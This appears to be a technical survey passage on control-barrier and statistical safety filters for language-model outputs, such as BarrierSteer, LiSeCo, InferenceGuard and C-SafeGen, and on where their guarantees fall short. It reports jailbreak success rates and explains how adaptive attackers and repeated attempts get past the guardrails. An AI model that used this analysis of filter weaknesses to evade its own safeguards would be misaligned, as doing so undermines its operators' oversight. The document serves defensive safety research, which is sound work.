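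Most of the proof concerns $J$. For a single attention head,

$$J = a\,U\big(I + (y_1 - \bar y)\,y_k^\top P\big).$$

Here $a$ is the share of the last token's attention that goes to the first token, $\bar y$ is the attention-weighted average of all the vectors, and $P$ and $U$ are weight matrices. If $P$ is zero and $U$ is the identity, $J$ is $aI$, which can produce every direction, so its determinant is not zero. The determinant is also a real-analytic function of the weights, as in the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different vectors, so it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At any given state, then, almost every choice of weights lets the first token push the last one in any direction the controller chooses.

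### The theorem's conditions

The classifier has to be twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks. Silvestre and colleagues suggest replacing a ReLU classifier with a smooth approximation.

The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the control. Since $J$ is proportional to $a$, the push needed when the first token gets a thousandth of the last token's attention is roughly a thousand times as large as when it gets all of it. As with the car's brakes, the barrier doesn't guarantee safety if it requires more control than the controller can deliver.

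The guarantee for "almost every choice of weights" also covers only each state separately, whereas a safety filter needs one set of weights that works at every state the system passes through. Suppose the determinant were $w - x$, with a single weight $w$ and a single state variable $x$. Only one value of $w$ fails at any fixed state, but every value of $w$ fails at the state $x = w$. Singh and colleagues, who build on this theorem, point out that someone therefore has to check the determinant of a particular trained model over the whole region in which the vectors will move.

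The guarantee covers one pass through the layers, and each new token starts another pass from a new state, as Silvestre and colleagues describe. The theorem requires every pass to start with both $h$ and $\psi$ non-negative, but it does not ensure that the next pass will, even if the last one ended safely. The new pass begins with a different last token, and the classifier scores it against a different prompt. It is as if someone picked up the car every few seconds and set it down in front of another wall. The barrier prevents a collision only if the car lands far enough from the wall.

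The requirement is stricter than necessary in one respect, because only the vector that leaves the last layer determines the next token. A bad score midway through the network does no harm if it recovers by the last layer. A pass that starts outside the safe set may still end safely, though the theorem does not cover this case. Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments and leave the design of a controller to others.

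### Keeping a fixed clearance

A barrier of this kind allows the score to sit right at the threshold, where a small error in the classifier or the model could mean failure. The filter by Singh and colleagues keeps $h$ above a margin $\varepsilon$ and restores a larger clearance $h_c$ if the system has come too close. One of their penalty functions is

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h - \varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. They require the penalty to decay towards its value at $h_c$, at a rate set by a constant $\beta$. In terms of $h$, this means

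$$\dot h \ge w(h) = \beta\,\frac{V(h) - V(h_c)}{|V'(h)|}.$$

With their settings of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, the clearance has to rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is 0.2. At 0.3 it may not fall, and at 0.4 it may fall at a rate of up to 0.28. A system that starts above $h_c$ can therefore never drop below it, and one that starts between $\varepsilon$ and $h_c$ can never drop below its starting point:

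$$h(t) \ge \min\{h(0),\, h_c\}.$$

The control still acts only through the second derivative, so the starting state must already satisfy the rate condition. With a clearance of 0.2, for example, the score must be improving fast enough before the filter acts. Anyone can check this for a given prompt before generation starts, but Singh and colleagues have no method for prompts that fail.

The margin also lets the filter handle a classifier that isn't smooth. If a smooth substitute is always within 0.03 of the original classifier, and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 for the substitute, then the margin for the original is at least 0.07.

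Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle, and one attention head. The last two rows show 40 trials for each strength of an adversarial disturbance:

| | Ordinary barrier | Strict-margin filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
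| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The larger clearance took about 56 times as much control effort. Even without a disturbance, 2 of the 150 trials fell below the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suggest this happened because the computer held each control value fixed until the next update, whereas the theorem assumes continuous adjustment. A delay matters most near the margin because the penalty changes fastest there.

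Singh and colleagues are explicit that their guarantees are about this model and this score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The model doesn't represent separate layers, finite precision, causal masking (the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones) or sampling. (Silvestre and colleagues say their own result holds with causal masking.) The control has no size limit, and the certificate no longer holds if the vectors leave the region where the conditions have been checked.

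### From a polytope to a barrier in hidden-state space

Other methods drop the continuous model of depth and edit the hidden state at one layer, once per token. SaP, which Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause introduced in 2025, represents the safe region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In the version that Tran and colleagues tested, a network converts the hidden state into 16,384 features, and 30 linear inequalities on those features define the region. If a vector violates an inequality, SaP uses gradient descent to search for a nearby vector that satisfies them all. SaP projects vectors onto a constraint set without using a law of motion, so it doesn't predict where they will go next.

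BarrierSteer replaces the linear inequalities with neural networks and the search with a formula. Take a single barrier $b$, and let $z_t$ be the hidden state for the current token. Tran and colleagues treat the change since the previous token as the proposed action:

$$u_0 = z_t - z_{t-1}.$$

If $b(z_t)$ is negative, they look for the closest permitted action,

$$\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(z_t)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\, b(z_t),$$

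and replace $z_t$ with $z_{t-1} + u^*$. This is the quadratic program for a control barrier function with $A = 0$ and $B = \nabla b^\top$, so the solution is

$$z_t' = z_t + \max\left\{0,\ \frac{-\alpha\, b(z_t) - \nabla b(z_t)\cdot u_0}{\|\nabla b(z_t)\|^2}\right\}\nabla b(z_t).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and Tran and colleagues use 0.01 in their main experiments. A one-dimensional example with $b(z) = z$ shows what the formula does:

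| Previous state | Current state | Proposed change | Smallest permitted change | State after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| −1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.012 | −0.988 |
| −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | −1 |

In the first row, the formula cancels the drop caused by the latest token and returns the state to the safe set. In the second row, it also cancels the drop, but the new state is still unsafe because the previous one was. In the third row, it leaves an unsafe state unchanged because that state is better than the previous one. For a state outside the safe set, the theorem guarantees only that the violation shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ per step. With $\alpha = 0.01$, halving the violation takes 69 steps.

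### Assuming the model's dynamics away

The general barrier condition applies to a law of the form $\dot z = f(z) + g(z)u$, where $f$ is what the system does by itself. Tran and colleagues set $f$ to zero and $g$ to the identity, which leaves

$$\dot z = u.$$

The model's own motion survives only as the proposal $u_0$, which the filter is free to overrule. With the drift included, the condition would be

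$$\nabla b \cdot \big(f(z) + u\big) \ge -\alpha\, b(z).$$

If the model's own computation lowers $b$ by 0.3 at each token, a control that only just satisfies the simplified condition falls short of the full condition by 0.3.

If "velocity equals control" held for the car, the driver could set the speed directly and stop instantly from 20 m/s. The stopping distance would be zero, and every state short of the wall would be viable. Here, too, the assumption removes the difference between separating safe states from unsafe ones and being able to stay in the safe ones. If $u$ has no limits, some $u$ satisfies the inequality wherever the gradient of $b$ is not zero, so practically any smooth classifier counts as a barrier function.

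In a real transformer, the control has much less influence on the next state than the equation implies. BarrierSteer edits the vector at layer 20. The next token's vector at layer 20 depends on that token and on the keys and values that the layers up to 20 have stored for earlier tokens. The edit comes too late to change those keys and values, so it can affect the next layer-20 vector only by changing which token comes next. Tran and colleagues use greedy decoding. If the edit leaves the top-ranked token the same, the next vector at layer 20 is therefore exactly what it would have been without steering. (The edit does remain in the caches of the later layers, where it can influence the choice of later tokens.)

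Tran and colleagues defend the simplification as a local approximation for a single step, which they renew at every token. They note that similar approximations have worked for other generative models, including diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise. They also say that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property and doesn't extend to the text itself. BarrierSteer is therefore a steering method whose formula comes from barrier theory, and its value depends on how well it performs in tests.

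### Results against attacks

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on responses to 320 harmful requests and tested them on 80 others. The "standard attacks" below are nine methods that were also used to produce the training data. The adaptive attack adjusts to the defended model and was not used in training. The figures for BarrierSteer and SaP are averages over repeated training runs.

| Model | Standard attacks: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | SaP | BarrierSteer |
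|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all attacks of familiar kinds, even for requests it hadn't been trained on, but it helped much less against the unfamiliar attack on three of the four models. On Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation between training runs was 23 percentage points, so the same training procedure can produce barriers of very different quality. On Llama2-7B, adding safety reminders to the prompt did about as well against the adaptive attack (2%), but it made the model refuse 68% of harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 43% for BarrierSteer and 42% with no defence.

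The same classifier labelled the training responses and judged the final ones, a weakness shared with the BRT-Align experiments. There is better evidence that the improvement comes partly from the direction and size of the correction, not just from detecting harm. Tran and colleagues also tried using the learned barrier only as an alarm, then either applying a fixed steering vector or removing a fixed direction from the hidden state. Both versions did substantially worse.

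### What stronger steering costs

A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. For Qwen2-1.5B:

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
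| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The standard attacks fail even at the weakest setting, probably because most of the correction in the formula cancels the latest drop in the barrier, and that part barely depends on $\alpha$.

The score on arithmetic problems immediately drops from 24.9% to 13.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves the model's abilities. However, the barrier may not be the cause, because making the steering ten times weaker doesn't restore the score, and SaP and two fixed-direction methods also lower it to between 12% and 13%. A more likely cause is something these methods share, perhaps in how the software modifies this particular model. On the other three models, BarrierSteer changed the arithmetic score by less than two percentage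 points.

BarrierSteer is also fast, adding 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP with its usual 100 search steps. But SaP still takes 140 milliseconds with a single step, so the search accounts for only about a quarter of its time. Most of BarrierSteer's speed advantage must come from something other than replacing the search with a formula.

### Combining fourteen barriers

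An operator may want to forbid several kinds of harm at once, and the safe set is then the intersection of several sets. Tran and colleagues merge the barriers $b_1, \dots, b_K$ into one smooth function,

$$B(z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k(z)}.$$

$B$ is never larger than the smallest $b_k$, so if $B$ is non-negative, all the barriers are. The gap between $B$ and the smallest $b_k$ is at most $(\ln K)/\kappa$, or about 0.026 for 14 barriers and $\kappa = 100$. Merging the barriers therefore makes the filter only slightly more cautious than checking each one separately.

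One experiment trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, each on a different category of harm, such as fraud, violence or privacy violations, and tested them on new prompts from all 14 categories. Without steering, 22.8% of the responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average. All 14 together reduced it to 0.9%, or to 2.9% when they were linear classifiers instead of neural networks.

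A barrier trained on one category thus prevented most of the harm in the others. This suggests that each barrier learned a signal common to many harmful responses, more than the features of its own category. This is useful for an operator who wants broad protection, but less useful for one who wants to forbid fraud and still allow discussion of violence.

Merging barriers can also create a problem that none of them has alone. The gradient of $B$ is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with the most weight on the barriers furthest below zero. If two barriers are equally violated and their gradients point in opposite directions, the average can be zero, which makes the steering formula divide by zero.

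## What a guarantee for generated text has to assume

The car's filter comes with a proof that the car will never hit the wall, but no filter tested on language models has a proof that covers the finished text. Writing the car's proof as an argument with numbered premises helps show what is missing. Let $S$ be the set of states that the filter treats as safe.

1. The state is complete.
2. The failure set is correct, so every harmful state is in it.
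3. The law of motion is known, up to a disturbance with known bounds.
4. Wherever the system could leave $S$, the controller has an action that keeps it in $S$ whatever the disturbance does.
5. $S$ comes from a value function or barrier function and is an inner approximation of the viability kernel, so it contains no failed states.
6. The filter replaces a bad action before that action can do harm.

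It follows that a system that starts in $S$ never does harm. Suppose the state is in $S$ now. The controller has an action that keeps it there (4), and the filter applies such an action in time (6). The real next state is one of those the filter allowed for (1 and 3), so it is in $S$ too. It has not failed (5) and is therefore harmless (2). The same reasoning applies at every later step.

The prefix is a complete state for the model's own generation, but a single hidden state may not be, because of state aliasing. The failure set inherits any errors in the classifier or label that defines it, and satisfying the other premises doesn't correct them.

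### Steps too large for continuity

A continuous trajectory can't leave a set without crossing its boundary, so a continuous-time proof needs enough control only at the boundary. Text changes in discrete steps, so a single token can take it from well inside the safe set to failure. For example, after "These mushrooms are", the model may generate "poisonous" or "edible", and no prefix lies between the two. If the mushrooms are deadly, "edible" is a failure. Premise 4 must therefore hold at every state in $S$.

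The barrier condition changes too. As *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) explains, a discrete-time barrier function limits the difference between its next value and its present one, instead of its derivative. A gradient gives only an estimate of that difference. If the gradient of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then after a step $\delta$

$$h(x + \delta) \ge h(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

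A filter that uses the gradient needs enough reserve to cover the last term. With $L = 2$, that term is 0.01 for a step of length 0.1 and 100 for a step of length 10.

A token filter can avoid the estimate by appending each candidate token and scoring the result. Filtering is harder when the filter adds a vector, because the input is continuous. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) points out that the discrete-time condition on such an input is generally not convex unless the barrier function is concave. Suppose the failure set is the interval between −1 and 1, with $h = x^2 - 1$, and the system is at 2. A move $u$ is permitted if $u \geq -1$ or $u \leq -3$, but a move of −2 lands in the middle of the failure set. The permitted moves form two separate intervals, so a quadratic program can't represent them.

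Barrier proofs that treat depth as time also need a differential equation that describes the network well. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues give conditions for a simplified residual network, in which each layer adds a small multiple of a correction. Start from a fixed differential equation. For any error tolerance, a network with enough layers stays within that tolerance if

- the activation function is continuously differentiable;
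- the weights are bounded;
- the starting vectors lie in a compact set.

For example, the solution of $\dot z = -z$ falls from 1 to 0.368 in one unit of time. Also starting from 1, a network of 100 layers that each subtract 1% of their input ends at 0.366, a network of 10 layers that each subtract 10% ends at 0.349, and a single layer that subtracts 100% ends at 0.

This result lets the engineer choose the number of layers, but a trained model has a fixed number, and its corrections need not be small. A layer that adds $-2z$ to $z$ turns 1 into −1 without passing through 0, which no solution of a one-dimensional differential equation can do. A clearance like the one Singh and colleagues enforce could absorb some mismatch, but someone would first have to show that the mismatch is smaller than the clearance.

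### When every token is possible

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any continuation can be sampled. If we treat the random draw as a worst-case disturbance, a prefix is safe only if no continuation is harmful. No prefix is therefore safe as long as enough tokens remain to write something harmful.

Steering the hidden state doesn't help, because it changes each logit by a finite amount and so never makes a token's probability zero. For example, lowering a token's logit by 10 divides its odds by about 22,000, which reduces a probability of 10% to about 1 in 200,000.

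Masking a token sets its probability to zero. The controller's action is then the set of tokens it permits, and the token sampled from that set is the disturbance. For a worst-case guarantee, every permitted token must lead back into $S$, and at least one token must be permitted at every prefix. Top-k and top-p sampling also remove tokens, but they select by probability, so they can keep a harmful token and remove a harmless one.

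The alternative is to accept some risk and calculate it. In Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, the yes-or-no question of whether a system can avoid failure becomes a question about the probability of avoiding it. Let $p_n(x)$ be the highest probability with which any policy can stay in the constraint set $K$ for $n$ more steps. Then

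$$p_0(x) = \mathbf{1}_K(x), \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \mathbf{1}_K(x)\,\max_u \mathbb{E}\big[p_n(x')\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is 1 in $K$ and 0 in the failure set, and $x'$ is the random next state. The states where $p_n$ reaches a required level, such as 99%, form what Abate and colleagues call a maximally safe set. Their running example is a building in which only one room can be heated at a time and the temperatures vary with Gaussian noise. That noise has no bound, so no policy can keep the rooms within their limits in the worst case, but some policies are much more likely to succeed than others.

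In the graph with states A to D, suppose that an attempt to stay at C slips to D 1% of the time. The recursion gives these probabilities of survival:

| Steps to survive | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 100 | 38% | 0% | 37% | 0% |

The worst-case kernel was empty however rare the slip, but the recursion's survival probability depends on how often slips happen. If they happen once in a million attempts, C survives 100 steps with a probability of 99.99%. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability falls to zero whether slips are rare or common.

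### Small risks over a long reply

If the risk of failure is $\varepsilon$ at every token, the probability of completing $N$ tokens without failure is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per token gives an 18% risk of failure over 2,000 tokens. To keep that risk below 1%, the risk per token has to be below about 1 in 200,000.

An average risk per token isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose 1% of prompts carry a risk of 1% per token and the rest carry none. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but only about 1% of the 2,000-token replies fail. Almost every reply to a risky prompt fails, however, so an attacker who knows which prompts are risky can cause a failure almost every time.

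Barrier functions also work for random systems. Suppose $h$ never exceeds $M$, and the controller ensures that the *expected* next value is at least $\gamma h(x)$. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses Ville's inequality to bound the risk under such a condition. By this inequality, if a non-negative quantity starts at $W_0$ and never rises on average, the probability that it ever exceeds $\lambda$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$.

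With $\gamma = 1$, the quantity $M - h$ qualifies, and failure means that it exceeds $M$. A text that starts with $h$ at 90% of its maximum then has at most a 10% chance of *ever* failing. For smaller $\gamma$, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is at least

$$\gamma^n\,\frac{h(x_0)}{M}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same start, this guarantees only 33% after 100 tokens. The real risk may be much lower. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* criticizes such conditions because they use only the mean of the distribution, which can make them needlessly cautious. With text, we know the whole next-token distribution, but scoring every possible next prefix would take a lot of computation.

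### Why a positive average isn't safe

Averaging the safety value over what may happen next, as Pandya and colleagues do, can hide a chance of unavoidable failure. It also makes the verdict depend on the units of harm. Suppose an action leads to a state with value +1 with a probability of 90%, and to one with value −5 with a probability of 10%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4.$$

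A filter that accepts positive averages would allow this action.

If we score the bad state −10 instead of −5, the average becomes −0.1 and the filter rejects the action, even though the failure set and the probabilities haven't changed. Abate and colleagues' recursion avoids this problem because it averages survival probabilities instead of margins.

### Safe with probability one

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for responses that are safe with probability one. Each token has a non-negative safety cost $c_t$, and the discounted total must stay within a budget $d$. They add the remaining budget to the state:

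$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Since costs can't be negative, a budget that has run out never recovers, and from then on the cost of the task is infinite. The theorem is that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost is safe almost surely, because any positive probability of infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite.

The difficulty is therefore all in meeting the theorem's condition. Some policy must be able to stay within the budget with certainty from the given prompt, and the system must find an optimal policy. Sampling from the unmodified softmax won't meet this condition because it gives every token a nonzero probability, but the policy in the theorem chooses tokens itself and can give some of them zero probability.

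A second theorem allows the calculation to use the model's internal vectors if they reproduce the costs and transitions exactly. Ji and colleagues use the key-value cache and the final outputs, so aliasing is not the main problem here. They also replace the infinite cost with a large finite penalty and prove that the values converge as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, a risky response can still have a lower expected cost than a safe one. If the penalty is 1,000, for example, a response with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and no other cost has an expected cost of 1, while a safe response might cost 2.

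As with a safety value, discounting can make distant harm count for very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm scored at 100 uses less than 1 unit of the budget if it occurs at token 500.

The working system, InferenceGuard, approximates the optimal policy. A network trained on the unmodified model's responses predicts whether the budget will last, and a search keeps the most promising of several continuations. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B within a budget of 10, and 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. A policy that met the theorem's conditions would have scored 100% on both. Even with a perfect score on all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.09%, at 95% confidence. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work.

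### A guarantee about vectors

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, prove a guarantee about the model's hidden states. At each controlled layer, a linear probe with weights $w$ estimates an attribute such as toxicity from the hidden state $x$. If the estimate exceeds the limit $\alpha$, LiSeCo adds the shortest vector that brings it back:

$$\theta = \frac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha) - w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

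where $\nu$ converts the probe's output into a score. Suppose $w \cdot x = 3$, which the usual sigmoid function converts into a toxicity of 95%, and the limit is 5%. The vector then moves $w \cdot x$ to −2.94, exactly at the limit. There is no limit on the length of $\theta$, so this always works.

The theorem therefore gives the controller the control it needs over the hidden state, but not over the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove when control over the hidden state would lead to control over the text. The probe must equal, at *every* point of the vector space, the function that runs the remaining layers and then scores the output. They acknowledge that assumptions this strong rarely hold in practice. Their toxicity probes were about 90% accurate, and the remaining layers are not linear. With random sampling, the same hidden state can also lead to different texts with different scores,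 and a probe that gives each hidden state a single score cannot match them all.

One of their experiments shows how far apart the two can be. They steered English prompts towards Spanish and measured the average probability that the result was Spanish:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 98.7% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Poems | 98.7% | 81.6% | 98.9% |
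| European Parliament proceedings | 98.6% | 60.7% | 98.6% |
| Code | 88.9% | 28.7% | 93.1% |

The formula puts the hidden state within the limit as exactly for code as for ordinary sentences. Gemma often produced text in French or Portuguese.

### What samples can certify

When engineers can't prove that a learned safe set lies inside the kernel, they often test it and attach a statistical certificate, for example by *conformal prediction*. Suppose we record, for each of 99 test texts, how much the learned value overestimated the smallest margin that occurred. Let $q$ be the 95th smallest of these errors. If a new text comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least 95%. A filter can then accept only texts whose learned value is at least $q$.

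The texts must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all texts, including those the filter rejects. If that limit is 5% and the filter accepts one text in ten, up to half of the accepted texts could fail without violating the guarantee. These errors may all concern the same subject.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use related methods to certify a whole decoding procedure. They define the risk of a response as 1 minus the probability of "safe" that a guardrail model gives it, so the certificate inherits the guardrail's errors. If $\hat R$ is the average risk of $N$ test responses, one of their two upper bounds is the number $b > \hat R$ that solves

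$$\hat R \ln\frac{\hat R}{b} + (1 - \hat R)\ln\frac{1 - \hat R}{1 - b} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

If 1,000 test responses all have zero risk, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence.

As worded, the theorem bounds the risk of a response, but its proof supports only a bound on the *average* risk. Suppose the guardrail gives 10% of responses a risk of 1 and the rest a risk of 0. With 1,000 test responses, the bound is about 12%. The next response still has a 10% chance of exceeding that bound, while the theorem's wording allows only a 5% chance.

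A second theorem certifies several decoding settings at once by dividing the permitted error probability among them. For example, a total of 5% split evenly among ten settings would allow 0.5% for each.

### Resampling one claim at a time

C-SafeGen's decoding procedure, CSD, checks the text at the end of each claim, which it recognizes by a likely full stop or line break. If the guardrail flags the claim, CSD deletes it and tries again. If it makes no progress for long enough, it also perturbs the model's cache to vary its attempts.

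Kang and colleagues state that, without these perturbations, CSD produces exactly the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable texts. They assume that at least one acceptable text exists and that a flagged claim makes everything after it unacceptable too.

This theorem is false as stated, for the same reason that a token filter doesn't make the smallest change to the text as a whole. Suppose the model opens with either claim A or claim B, and the guardrail accepts both but rejects almost everything that can follow A. CSD keeps A once it has passed and resamples only the next claim, so it opens with A as often as the unfiltered model does, which is too often. The proof goes wrong in the sum over rejected attempts, which has an extra factor for the probability of acceptance.

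The same rule can trap CSD. If nothing acceptable can follow A, CSD will resample the second claim forever, even though acceptable texts that open with B exist. In viability theory's terms, A hasn't failed but is outside the viability kernel, and checking one claim at a time doesn't detect this. CSD could escape if it could also delete earlier claims or end the text after A.

The deletions prevent harm only if an operator holds back each claim until the check is complete. In the experiments, CSD took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when it reused the guardrail's earlier calculations. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

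### Users who adapt

All these certificates apply to future conversations that resemble the tested ones. Kang and colleagues included attacks in their tests but optimized them against the underlying model. An attacker who can try prompts on the complete system would look for ones that also get past the guardrail. If 0.3% of prompts in the certified distribution cause failures, even an attacker who samples prompts from it at random will find one after about 330 attempts on average.

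Users can break the assumption without being malicious. People often rephrase a question after a refusal, so the filter changes the prompts it receives. Test prompts collected without the filter don't include these rephrased questions.

The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *C-SafeGen* describes an extension that controls risk "asymptotically" when queries arrive one after another. The 2026 version has no theorem for this case and lists online certification as future work. Such a theorem would limit only the long-run average risk, so failures could still occur along the way.

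Control theory deals with opponents by treating them as worst-case disturbances. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, and *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* combine this with random dynamics. The controller maximizes the probability of success, while a rational adversary minimizes it. For avoiding failure, the recursion becomes

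$$p_{n+1}(x) = \mathbf{1}_K(x)\,\max_u \min_d \mathbb{E}\big[p_n(x')\big].$$

In a conversation, we can average over the model's tokens, because we know their probabilities, and take the worst case over the user's messages. Suppose ordinary messages cause failure 0.1% of the time, but one message, which only one user in 10,000 sends, causes it 40% of the time. The average risk across users is about 0.1%, while the worst-case risk is 40%.

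The horizon has to include repeated attempts. If the best attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who can try it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The minimum also runs over every message a user could type, and nobody can search them all.

### Premises and methods

The table shows how far each type of method satisfies the six premises. "Certificate" means a statistical bound from sampled conversations.

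| Premise | Token masking | Steering hidden states | Barrier through the layers | Learned safety value | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete state | Yes, apart from the user | Usually not | Yes, within one pass | Depends on the network's input | Not needed |
| 2. Correct failure set | Depends on a classifier | Depends on a classifier | Depends on a smooth classifier | Depends on a classifier or a measured outcome | Depends on a classifier |
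| 3. Known dynamics, bounded disturbance | Exact for the next token, no bound on the user | Simplified or left out | Continuous approximation | Learned from samples | Replaced by "future conversations resemble the tests" |
| 4. Enough control | Yes, if the text may always end | Over the hidden state, not the sampled token | Assumes no limit on the control | Not proved | Not needed |
| 5. Inner approximation | Not proved for learned scores | Not proved | Proved for the idealized model, under conditions | Not proved, but testable | Replaced by a bound on average risk |
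| 6. Acts before harm | Yes | Yes, if it changes the token in time | Yes, within one pass | Only if the warning comes early enough | Only if the operator holds back unchecked text |
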